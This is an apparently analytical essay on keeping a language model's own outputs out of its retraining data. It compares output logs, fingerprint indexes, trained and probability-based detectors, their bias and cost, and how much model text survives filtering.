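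If the model recites the Gettysburg Address to one user, every page that contains the speech will match the log, including pages from long before the model existed. Licence notices and common pieces of code cause the same problem. The StarCoder filter, for example, has no step to exclude generic code.

Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data, since a passage that appears both there and in the log is probably memorised human text. The provider can check each sequence against a Bloom filter of the original training corpus before storing it, and skip those already in the corpus. An archive from before the model's release would also work, and would cover human texts the developer never trained on.

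Proofreading is harder to handle. When a user asks a model to correct her essay, the log records the whole corrected essay as an output. If she then publishes it, the match is nearly perfect, even though she wrote almost every word. A watermark detector would usually not flag such an essay.

The provider can avoid most of these errors by not storing sequences that also appear in the user's prompt. In a 1,000-word essay with 15 single-word corrections, at most 195 of the 988 sequences of 13 words contain a correction, so no more than about 20% of the sequences would match. This is close to the 25% that would match in a model-written answer after someone had changed a tenth of its words, so a threshold on the share of matching sequences can't reliably separate the two. Masking the matched passages instead of discarding the whole essay reduces the harm from such mistakes.

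### Outputs the log cannot match

A translation shares almost no sequences with its original, so neither a Bloom filter nor MinHash will match a Polish article to the English answer it was translated from. An embedding model that handles both languages might, but Krishna and colleagues tested only English. The provider could also translate logged answers and fingerprint the translations, though another translator would choose different words.

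Summaries present another difficulty because they can resemble text that people write independently. A 50-word summary of a 400-word answer about black spot on roses keeps few of the answer's details and makes a general point that many people have made. The log probably holds thousands of answers on the subject, and a gardener's own summary of what she learned from a book would resemble some of them just as closely. A similarity threshold low enough to catch summaries of the model's answers would therefore also catch hers.

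Some outputs never enter the developer's log. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't send its answers to the developer. When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud service, that company may hold the records instead. Some business contracts include zero-retention terms, which forbid the provider to store prompts or answers. If such terms covered 30% of a model's outputs, even a perfect search of the log would find at most 70%. The missing outputs may be especially likely to reach the web, since businesses publish product descriptions, help pages and software.

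Providers also delete logs. In 2023, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days even if users had opted out of history storage, according to Krishna and colleagues. That is long enough to investigate abuse, but a developer may retrain a model a year or more after releasing it. Conversations deleted by then can't be matched against candidate text unless their fingerprints remain.

Products that store less content may become more common. In September 2026, OpenAI announced Private Intelligence, which can run safety checks without storing the content, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), an account of the company's developer conference.

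EU rules don't require a log either. The first draft of the code of practice on marking AI content required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", but the final version makes them optional, according to the law firm Freshfields. PLMJ, another law firm, says that under the code, logging is suitable for text but not sufficient by itself to comply with Article 50.

### How much storage a log needs

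Providers publish how many tokens their models process, including input, but seldom how many they generate. In May 2026, Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026). That total has probably grown since, because traffic through Google's model APIs alone rose from about 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion in October, according to O'Shei's *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (2026).

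The share of these tokens that the models generate isn't public. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) reports that across the industry, output tokens grew 30-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 while total tokens grew 39-fold, so output's share fell. If a tenth of Google's May total was output, its models generated 320 trillion tokens that month, or 800 billion answers of 400 tokens. The table shows roughly how much storage these answers would need.

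| Stored for each answer | Bytes per answer | Terabytes per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full text | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Every 13-word sequence, in a Bloom filter | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Every 13th sequence, in a Bloom filter | 110 | 90 |
| MinHash keys for 20 bands | 160 | 130 |
| Embedding of 1,500 four-byte numbers | 6,000 | 4,800 |

The estimate for full text is 320 times the 5 TB a month that Krishna and colleagues calculated for ChatGPT in 2023. Even so, a year of full text would take about 19,000 TB, while they put Google's search index at over 100,000 TB, so storage is unlikely to stop a large provider from keeping a log. Fingerprints don't always save space, since a complete set of 13-word sequences takes up nearly as much as the text, and an uncompressed embedding takes three times as much.

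The provider could store less by logging only the text that users see, leaving out the model's hidden reasoning and the messages it sends to other software. O'Shei notes that much of Google's token volume comes from its own products, such as Search, where a model may process many tokens for each short answer.

### Whether fingerprints protect privacy

Chat logs contain medical questions, legal problems and details about other people. A provider that kept only fingerprints of these logs would hold much less information that people could read, but this wouldn't fully solve the privacy problem.

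Embeddings offer the least protection because software can often reconstruct the text from them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this on passages of 60 to 80 characters, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Many of the failed reconstructions were still close to the original in meaning. Exact recovery would probably be rarer for longer text, such as a 400-word answer, but a partial reconstruction could still reveal a diagnosis.

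Their method requires training a separate reconstruction model for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method without this requirement. It recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the emails tested, whichever embedding model had processed them. A provider should therefore protect stored embeddings as carefully as the conversations themselves.

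Hashes are safer because nobody can reverse them, but someone who obtained the index could use it to test guesses. An intruder who knows 12 consecutive words of a stored answer can try every common word as the 13th until the filter reports a match, then move along by one word and repeat to recover the rest. Including a secret key in the hash prevents this unless the intruder also steals the key. Storing only every 13th sequence also helps, because after the end of one stored sequence the intruder would have to guess the next 13 words at once.

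Filtering a corpus creates less privacy risk than the public detection service Krishna and colleagues had in mind, because only the provider needs to search the index. But the provider can still use the index to check whether a particular sentence appeared in someone's conversation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fingerprints that the provider can connect to a person are likely to count as personal data, which people can ask to have deleted.

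Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI-generated text could justify temporarily refusing such requests, for example when the records are needed for a legal claim. A provider that only wanted cleaner training data would probably have a weaker case.

Deletion is also technically awkward. The provider can't remove one person's sequences from a Bloom filter, because other entries may share the same bits. It could build a new filter each month and discard old ones, but that deletes everyone's fingerprints together. With the index by Yang and colleagues, the provider can withdraw one dataset without rebuilding the rest, which works well for large batches. To delete one user's fingerprints, the provider would have to record which ones came from that user, and that record would make the index more sensitive.

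## Classifiers that recognise model-written text

A classifier judges a text from its wording alone, so it doesn't need a log or a key. A developer can run it on any page, including translations and pages written before providers used watermarks.

Developers train some classifiers on labelled examples of human and machine text. Other classifiers need no examples, because they measure how probable a text is according to an existing language model.

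### Trained classifiers

The simplest trained classifiers count words. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained one on Czech newspapers, magazines and books published between 2009 and 2019, along with GPT-4o's imitations of them. The classifier learned how much more common each word is in the machine text and combined this evidence across each document. It misjudged fewer than 1% of new texts of the same kinds.

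More capable classifiers are small language models trained further to output a single number, *q*, the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text. Drayson and colleagues built three of these classifiers. They trained them on MAGE, which combines human texts from ten sources, including news, reviews and scientific writing, with text by 27 language models. They then tested the classifiers on other MAGE texts and on 1,562 texts from four new sources and GPT-4, which was also absent from the training examples.

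The table gives accuracy and AUC. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random machine text higher than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | AUC, familiar text | AUC, unfamiliar text | Accuracy, familiar text | Accuracy, unfamiliar text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 0.982 | 0.846 | 0.940 | 0.806 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.971 | 0.817 | 0.954 | 0.812 |
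| ModernBERT | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.861 |

RoBERTa ranked familiar texts almost as well as ModernBERT but did much worse on unfamiliar ones, and even ModernBERT misjudged about one unfamiliar text in seven. A classifier's results on familiar text are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the web.

Neural classifiers also tend to be overconfident. Much more than 2% of the texts that score 0.98 may be human-written. Drayson and colleagues corrected for this partly by dividing the classifier's raw output by a constant before converting it into a probability. For example, a raw output of 4 converts to 0.98, but after division by 2 it converts to 0.88. The ranking of the texts stays the same, but the scores become more accurate estimates, which matters if a developer uses them as weights.

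### Tests based on probability

Language models favour probable words, so their text is usually less surprising to another language model than human text is. The average surprise of a text with *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token *t*. Perplexity is the exponential of this number.

Al Ali and colleagues used a small Llama model to measure average surprise, which was 3.30 for their human Czech texts and 2.14 for GPT-4o's imitations, with standard deviations of just under 0.3. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.72 would misclassify only about 2% of each set. But human-written abstracts of university theses from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, and human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40. The same threshold would flag about 85% of both as model-written.

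Two well-known methods try to separate the style of a text from the predictability of its subject. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes many slightly reworded copies of a text and calculates

*d* = ln *p*(original) − average of ln *p*(copies)

A model generates words to which it assigns high probability, so nearly any change makes its text less probable and *d* is large. Changes to a human text are more likely to raise its probability, which keeps *d* small. The method takes a lot of computation, because with 100 copies the scoring model must process each document 101 times.

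Binoculars (Hans et al., 2024) uses two similar language models. It divides the text's average surprise under one model by a baseline, which is how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first. Suppose a chatbot is asked for a story about a tax inspector who keeps llamas. The word "llama" is surprising in a paragraph about tax returns, so the story might have an average surprise of 2.8, high enough to pass for human. But the situation is hard for both models to predict, so the baseline is also high, perhaps 3.5, which gives a ratio of 0.8. A human story with the same baseline and an average surprise of 3.5 would have a ratio of 1.

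### Did a machine write it, or did this model?

These classifiers estimate whether any language model wrote a text. A developer who wants to exclude one model's outputs needs to know whether that model wrote the text. Filtering with these classifiers can still catch those outputs, but it also removes text by other models.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. That is more than double Pew's estimate for July, but Pew counted only English pages and didn't correct for its detector's errors. If one model had produced a fifth of this text, a perfect general detector would remove five pages for every page by that model. Losing the other four is acceptable if the developer has other reasons to avoid machine text, and necessary if the aim is the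 one Hubinger and colleagues discuss, a model that never learns to predict AI-written text.

Current language models can identify the lab whose model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the source of each text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from the other eight labs. It could seldom name the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

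A developer at one of the three large labs could therefore use such a model to remove text by all the models in its family, including older ones. This would also remove some text by competitors' models. Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic has accused both companies of training their models on Claude's answers, which would explain the resemblance. These texts may contain some of Claude's habits even though Claude didn't write them.

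### Scoring text under the developer's own weights

An outsider who uses Binoculars has to judge a text with whatever open models are available. The developer has the exact weights of the model it is looking for, so it can calculate the probability of each token under the policy that may have produced it. It can compare this with the probability under a reference model, such as an earlier one trained mostly on human text. The evidence from the whole text is

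Λ = Σ ln(*p*ₜ / *r*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is a token's probability under the deployed model and *r*ₜ is its probability under the reference model. If each token in a 200-token passage is 10% more probable under the deployed model, the passage as a whole is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as probable.

This comparison reduces the problem with thesis abstracts, since both models predict formulaic abstracts easily. It should also survive light editing better than a watermark, because replacing a word lowers the evidence at that position but the surrounding words still count.

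The main difficulty is that the developer doesn't know the prompt. If someone asked for a complaint to an airline in the voice of a pirate, the answer was probable given that request but may look improbable without it. The reference model is also only a stand-in for human writers. If the deployed model was trained on text about an event that the reference model's training data didn't cover, it will also assign human articles about that event a higher probability than the reference model does, and Λ will be misleadingly high.

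Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this second problem with reference models that differ from the developer's only in the order of their training data. Language models remember recent training examples better than early ones, so the order leaves a faint trace in their text. The developer returns to a copy of the model saved late in training and repeats the remaining training several times, each time with the same data in a new random order. The test score is

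*z* = (ℓ₀ − μ) / σ

where ℓ₀ is the log-probability of the text under the original model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its log-probability under the repeats. Someone who writes without the model can't be influenced by the order of its training data, so a human text is no more likely to favour the original than any of the repeats. The false-positive rate should therefore be the same for every genre and every group of writers, which is a rare advantage in a classifier.

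The signal is weak, though. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the method on the open model OLMo 2 with two reference models and samples of 640 tokens. The median p-value was 0.006 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 0.001 for the one with 7 billion. In a quarter of trials, it was above 0.14 for the smaller version and 0.06 for the larger. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would catch between half and three quarters of the samples. Each sample combined at least 20 short passages, so these results don't apply directly to a single web page.

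Further training weakens the trace. In tests with very small models, the method stopped working once the model was fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of its original training set. Providers train their chat models further after pretraining, so they would probably have to put the reference models through the same stages.

Another version of the test, which requires no retraining, counts the eight-token sequences that a text shares with each batch of training data and checks whether matches become more common towards the end of training. It needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, far more than most pages contain, but Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could use it to estimate how much of a social media platform's text came from its model.

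### Weighting documents instead of deleting them

A developer can use a classifier's score without setting a threshold. Drayson and colleagues draw training texts at random and give each one the weight

*w*ᵢ = (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*b* / Σⱼ (1 − *q*ⱼ)^*b*

so that texts with a low probability of being machine-written come up more often. The exponent *b* corrects for a classifier that leans towards calling texts machine-written, as theirs did because 71% of its training examples were. They calculated it from the threshold that gave the best classification results, 0.8674, which makes *b* about 7.5. A text with a *q* of 0.1 is then 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with a *q* of 0.5. The software draws one and a half times as many texts as the pool contains, and can draw the same text up to ten times.

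They tested this by running GPT-2 and SmolLM2 through nine rounds of the kind of loop used in their collapse experiments, with Wikipedia text and two methods of choosing tokens for each model. This time, each round trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on a mixture of human passages and passages in which a model had written the last 256 of 512 tokens.

The table shows perplexity on human text when human passages made up a third of the mixture and the rest came from both the latest and earlier rounds. Lower figures are better.

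| Model and method of choosing tokens | Start | After nine rounds, unfiltered | After nine rounds, weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, 50 most probable tokens | 29.3 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, all tokens | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, 50 most probable tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, probable tokens favoured slightly | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Weighted sampling prevented most of the damage. Surprisingly, on a mixture with equal amounts of human and generated text, it gave better models than a perfect filter that removed every generated passage. This held for both models and both methods of choosing tokens.

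Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text can be useful alongside plenty of human text. However, part of the gain may come from a larger training set, since weighted sampling enlarged the set by half and they don't say whether they did the same for the perfect filter. The advantage also appeared only with the equal mixture.

Either way, a method that beats a perfect filter by keeping some machine text doesn't remove all of the model's influence. The experiment measured how well each model predicts human Wikipedia articles, and a generated passage can improve those predictions while still containing phrases and opinions that the policy tends to produce. Most of the generated passages that remain are ones the classifier mislabels as human. The software can draw a text up to ten times, so some of these passages may have more weight in training than they would without a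 filter. This is acceptable for a developer who only wants to avoid model collapse, but one who wants to limit collective influence needs to measure how much of the model's text remains.

Drayson and colleagues experimented on small models, with 117 million and 360 million parameters. They only fine-tuned the models, because pretraining a new one in each round would have cost too much. They note that the results may not extend to tasks such as writing code. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that collapse is worse in larger models, which would make their method more useful for those models.

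### How accurate current detectors are

The best detectors have improved greatly. Desai and colleagues tested current models and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt asking who wrote the text, caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English human documents. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human documents. One co-author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so the comparison isn't fully independent. However, Desai and colleagues point out that the evaluation company Vals AI had already found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors in September 2026.

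Visokay and colleagues, who have no stated connection to a detector company, found lower detection rates for open detectors. They set the thresholds so that the detectors wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written benchmark text. The table shows how much AI-written text each detector caught. Both the English test, RAID, and the test in other languages mostly contain text by models from around 2023.

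| Detector | English | Other languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open version of Pangram | 72% | 36% |
| Binoculars with the Falcon-7B models | 73% | 15% |

The commercial Pangram 4 detected 71% of the same non-English texts, so those texts contain signs of machine writing that the open detectors miss.

Ordinary web pages are harder for detectors to classify than benchmark texts. Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when almost no text on the web came from language models. The open Pangram detector was expected to flag 1% of pages, but it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates had triggered the detector. Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period. Binoculars, which had matched the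 open Pangram detector on English benchmarks, could barely distinguish AI-written web pages from human-written ones.

A developer who knows a detector's error rates can correct its estimate of how many pages contain AI text. Suppose a share θ of pages contains AI text, and the detector flags a share *c* of those pages and a share *f* of the others. It then flags θ*c* + (1 − θ)*f* of all pages. If a detector with a *c* of 72.5% and an *f* of 4.5% flags 20% of an archive, θ is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, which lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of website. The correction can't identify which flagged pages are false positives, so it helps a developer measure the amount of AI text but not filter it out.

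Combining detectors helps only if each adds information. The open Pangram detector and Binoculars made almost independent mistakes on human pages, and only about 0.3% of those pages were flagged by both. Removing only the pages that both flag would therefore spare nearly all human pages, but it would also miss most of the model-written pages that the open detector catches, because Binoculars recognised model-written web pages poorly.

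Detectors disagree more on text written by both a person and a model. On 258 essays and scientific texts written with a model's help, the open Pangram detector flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. In a smaller sample by Desai and colleagues, the six leading models detected machine wording in roughly 77–81% of texts that AI had written, rewritten or polished from a person's ideas. Some of these texts were edited very lightly, in some cases with only about 2% of the words changed, and missing those would leave little of the model's text in a corpus.

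### False positives by group and genre

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously flagged about a fifth of the Chinese students' essays. Those essays had particularly low perplexity, probably because the students used a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences.

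*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this study, also reports that false positives fell greatly when ChatGPT edited the students' word choices to sound more like a native speaker's, and rose when it simplified the American essays. A corpus filter with this bias would discard the students' original essays and keep the versions ChatGPT had edited.

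Later tests suggest that this bias isn't inevitable. In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native speakers were harder for a language model to predict than essays by native children, averaging 3.48 against 3.19 on a measure of unpredictability. Czech has many word endings, so learners make more grammatical mistakes, and these outweigh the effect of a smaller vocabulary. The word-counting classifier flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Al Ali and colleagues also found no systematic bias in a fine-tuned classifier or a commercial detector.

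Genre had a much larger effect. The same word-counting classifier was almost perfect on newspapers and books, but it wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, mentions false-positive rates of up to 8% for some types of journal in medical informatics. Academic writers and language models both follow fixed conventions.

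A developer can also cause more false positives by choosing looser settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a detection. Counting "mixed" labels too raised both rates, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when less confident results also counted. A developer filtering a corpus would want to catch partly generated text, and so has a reason to choose these settings.

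Classifiers can make the most errors on languages with few speakers online. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of human passages as machine-written. It tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text. Tests based on probability wrongly flagged only 0.6–1.4% of human passages after the experimenters set the thresholds on Kazakh human text, but these tests missed much of the machine text.

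The Kazakh result also illustrates the limits of setting a separate threshold for each language, genre and type of website. A developer can use pages from before 2022 to give each group the same false-positive rate. This protects human text, but leaves more of the model's own text wherever the classifier is weak. It also works only for groups the developer can identify, and a web page seldom reveals its author's first language. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for detector bias, covers seven characteristics, including dialect, age and political leaning, and many of these would be just as hard to determine from a page.

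### What a biased filter teaches the next model

A watermark detector's chance false positives are almost a random sample of human writing, but a classifier's are the human documents that most resemble machine text. If a group makes up a share *g* of the human documents, its share after filtering is

*g*(1 − *f*_g) / (1 − *f*)

where *f*_g is the group's false-positive rate and *f* is the rate for all human documents. Suppose second-language writers produced 10% of the human documents. With the error rates from the 2023 study, their share would fall to 4.3%. With the Czech classifier's rates for essays, it would fall only to 9.8%.

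The next model would then train on fewer examples of these people's style and subjects, and would probably become worse at predicting their writing. If the corpus had lost most of its thesis abstracts, the model would also learn a distorted version of scientific writing.

A similar distortion affects individual phrases. Suppose a phrase appears in 1,000 of every million human documents, and the deployed model overuses it. A classifier that has learned to associate the phrase with the model might flag 20% of the human documents containing it but only 1% of the others. After filtering, the phrase appears in about 808 of every million remaining human documents. The next model trained on them then underestimates how often people use the phrase by about a fifth.

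The deployed model therefore influences the corpus even if the filter removes all of its text, because the filter also discards human documents that resemble the model's writing. For example, Desai and colleagues found that current models list hedged claims as a sign of AI-written prose, but careful scientists hedged their claims long before language models existed.

### Drift

A classifier is less reliable on text from models whose output was not in its training data. The Czech word-counting classifier, trained on GPT-4o's text, missed only 1.1% of GPT-4o-mini's texts but 26.9% of Llama 3.1's. Classifiers that rely on a language model's general knowledge have a similar weakness. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact source for about half the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026.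 Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, but attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's to Claude.

A developer has an advantage in detecting its own model's text because it can generate as many examples as it needs, with typical prompts and settings, and retrain the classifier whenever it releases a new model. Recent human examples are harder to obtain. If the classifier is trained on human text from before 2022 and new machine text, it may learn to recognise when a text was written instead of whether a person wrote it. People who pick up phrases from chatbots also make human and machine text harder to tell apart.

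Dates can mislead current models too. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models as proof that a text was human. When it did this with human texts that AI had rewritten or polished, its accuracy in judging the wording fell from 80% to 35%. A machine-rewritten page that keeps its old date could therefore escape such a filter. But the effect seems limited, because changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of the model's judgements about the wording.

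Drift is hard to measure on the live web because recent pages have no reliable labels. If a detector flags fewer pages this year, there may be less AI text or the detector may be missing more of it. Visokay and colleagues allow for a change in the detectors' error rates after 2021, but their data can't separate a change in recall from a change in the amount of AI text, so they have to assume recall changed only slightly.

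### The cost of scoring a corpus

Some commercial detectors are too expensive to run on a whole corpus. Desai and colleagues calculated that checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words would cost $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol. A trillion tokens is about a billion such documents, which would cost $376 million or $27 million to check. Large training corpora contain many trillions of tokens. A developer that runs its own detector would pay less.

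The open detectors are more practical. Visokay and colleagues scored 30.1 texts per second with the open version of Pangram and 10.6 with Binoculars. At those speeds, one system would take about a year to score a billion pages with Pangram and about three years with Binoculars. A thousand systems would take about 9 hours with Pangram and 26 with Binoculars.

Scoring under the developer's own weights takes more computation because the model is larger. Scoring a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so scoring a corpus takes about a third of the computation of training the model on it once. Comparing the scores with those of a reference model of the same size doubles this, and the method based on reordered training data requires still more models.

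By the same estimate, running a classifier of ModernBERT's size (150 million parameters) on the corpus takes only about 0.05% of the computation needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on it. The developer could run this classifier on every document and use its own model to score only those the classifier is unsure about. If these made up 5% of the text, scoring them with both the deployed model and a reference model of the same size would add about 3% to the training computation.

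## What the remaining text can still do

None of the four defences catches all of the model's outputs, so some will stay in the retraining corpus. Their effect depends on how many remain and on what the next model can learn from them.

### How much a filter leaves

Suppose the model wrote a share *s* of the corpus, the filter has a recall of *R*, and its false-positive rate is *F*. After filtering, the model's text amounts to *s*(1 − *R*) of the original corpus and human text to (1 − *s*)(1 − *F*). The residual share, *s*′, is therefore:

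*s*′ = *s*(1 − *R*) / [*s*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *F*)]

The table applies this to a corpus of one billion documents, a tenth of them written by the model, and assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. The recall figures are OpenAI's detection rates for watermarked 400-token passages with none, a tenth, or a quarter of their words replaced.

| Recall | Own outputs left | Human documents discarded | Residual share |
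|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 5 million | 9 million | 0.56% |
| 66% | 34 million | 9 million | 3.7% |
| 17% | 83 million | 9 million | 8.5% |

False positives hardly affect the residual share. At 95% recall, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the share only from 0.56% to 0.58%, although the filter then discards 45 million human documents. A looser threshold lowers the residual share only because it raises recall.

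The remaining share also depends on the initial share. If the model wrote 2% of the corpus, a recall of 95% reduces its share to 0.1%. If it wrote 10%, reaching 0.1% requires a recall of 99.1%.

A real corpus contains both edited and unedited passages. Suppose half of the model's outputs are unedited, 30% are lightly edited and 20% are heavily edited, and the detector does as well on each kind as in OpenAI's tests. Its overall recall is then 71%, which leaves a residual share of 3.2%. Heavily edited texts make up 20% of the model's outputs before filtering but 57% of those that remain. A developer who wants to know what the next model could learn from the remaining text should therefore study texts that got past the filter rather than a random sample of the model's answers.

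### Why filters miss the same texts

A developer can run several filters and remove any document that at least one of them flags. Two filters that each catch 80% of the model's outputs would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, because each would miss a fifth of what the other missed. If they missed exactly the same texts, the second filter would add nothing. The share of outputs that both miss is 4% + 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

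Misses are correlated when some texts are hard for every filter. Suppose three quarters of the outputs are long and unedited, and each filter catches 95% of them. The other quarter are short or edited, and each filter catches 35% of them. Each filter still catches 80% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, two filters together catch only 89%, and a third of the same kind would raise this only to 93%. If misses were fully independent, three filters would catch 99.2%.

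The table lists texts that tend to get past more than one method. Attached metadata seldom helps with any of them.

| Text | Watermark | Output log | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence product review | Too few free word choices | Works if the wording is unchanged | Too few words to judge |
| Standard piece of code | Few free choices | Also matches code that people wrote | Little personal style |
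| Thorough paraphrase | Mostly destroyed | No long sequences left | May still work |
| Translation by other software | Destroyed | No shared wording | May still work |
| Unmarked text from a customer with a zero-retention contract | Never applied | Never stored | May still work |

Watermark detectors and classifiers both fail on short texts because they add up weak evidence from many words. A provider can match a short text exactly against a log of its model's outputs, but an index of 13-word sequences will miss a 12-word reply. Standard code also appears in human text, so a provider that leaves such sequences out of its index to avoid false matches can't recognise the model's copies of that code.

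The log and the classifier therefore complement a watermark better than a second watermark detector would. To measure how much they add, the developer can shorten, edit and translate sample outputs as users do, run every filter on the same texts, and count the texts that all the filters miss. Multiplying the miss rates from separate tests would probably overstate how much the filters catch together.

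Combining filters also removes more human text. If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of human documents and their mistakes are independent, together they discard almost 2%.

### Habits spread over many documents

Most of a model's habits are slight preferences that appear in a great many documents, such as a favourite phrase. Let *t* be the share of documents in the training corpus that contain the phrase, and *h* the share of human documents that do. A model trained on this corpus uses the phrase in a share *a* × *t* of its own documents, where *a* is the amplification. If the model's text then makes up a share *s*′ of the next corpus after filtering, the phrase's new frequency is

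*t*_next = *a* · *s*′ · *t* + (1 − *s*′) · *h*

Suppose 1% of human documents contain the phrase and the model doubles whatever frequency it learns. With a residual share of 30%, the share of documents in the corpus containing the phrase rises from 1% to 1.3% after one round, 1.48% after two and 1.59% after three, and settles at 1.75%. With a residual share of 2%, it settles at 1.02%.

The frequency settles where *t* and *t*_next are equal, which is at

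*t*\* = (1 − *s*′)*h* / (1 − *a* · *s*′)

This works only if *a* · *s*′ is less than 1. Otherwise each round adds at least as much as the last, and the frequency keeps rising until the phrase is so common that the model can no longer multiply its frequency. The table shows the frequency at which a phrase with a human frequency of 1% would settle.

| Amplification | *s*′ = 30% | *s*′ = 2% | *s*′ = 0.56% |
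|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 1.02% | 1.01% |
| 10 | No limit | 1.23% | 1.05% |
| 50 | No limit | No limit | 1.38% |

A model that reproduces frequencies exactly has an amplification of 1 and causes no drift, however much of the corpus it wrote. When amplification is moderate, an imperfect filter prevents nearly all of the drift. The main concern is the few habits that the model exaggerates enormously. A developer can look for these by comparing a phrase's frequency in the training corpus with its frequency in the model's answers.

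Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain how the way a model picks its answers can amplify an imbalance in its training data. Suppose two thirds of the hospital workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label will call all of them nurses. If people post these labels online and the developer trains on them, the next model's training data will contain an even larger share of nurses. A model that draws its labels at random, in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the ratio at two to one.

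The worry is old. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking their translation software's output because they feared the software would train on its own translations.

Their analysis assumes that the error is added instead of multiplied. Each model's outputs differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure of bias, such as the share of nurses. Each round adds *m* human examples and *k* model-generated ones to a growing dataset. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias of the model's outputs never moves further from the human level than

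(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

If *s*′ is the model's share of the new examples, this limit equals δ / (1 − *s*′). It is 5δ when the model produces 80% of the new examples, 2δ when it produces half, and 1.006δ when it produces 0.56%. The last figure is close to δ, the error that a model makes even when it trains only on human text, and better filtering can't reduce δ. The additive form also fits a habit like OpenAI's goblins, which the same training reward could bring back even if the corpus contained no goblins.

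Taori and Hashimoto tested these predictions on images and text. In one image test, half the pictures showed dogs, and a classifier labelled 80% of the new examples used to train its successors. After dozens of rounds, the share of pictures labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8%. When the model labelled half the new examples, the share rose by 0.3%.

The results were much worse when the initial error was large. In photographs of activities such as cooking, humans labelled the person as a woman about 70% of the time, and the first model did so 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model's figure was 97% when it labelled 80% of the new examples and 95% when it labelled half. Reducing the model's share from 80% to half would therefore have helped very little.

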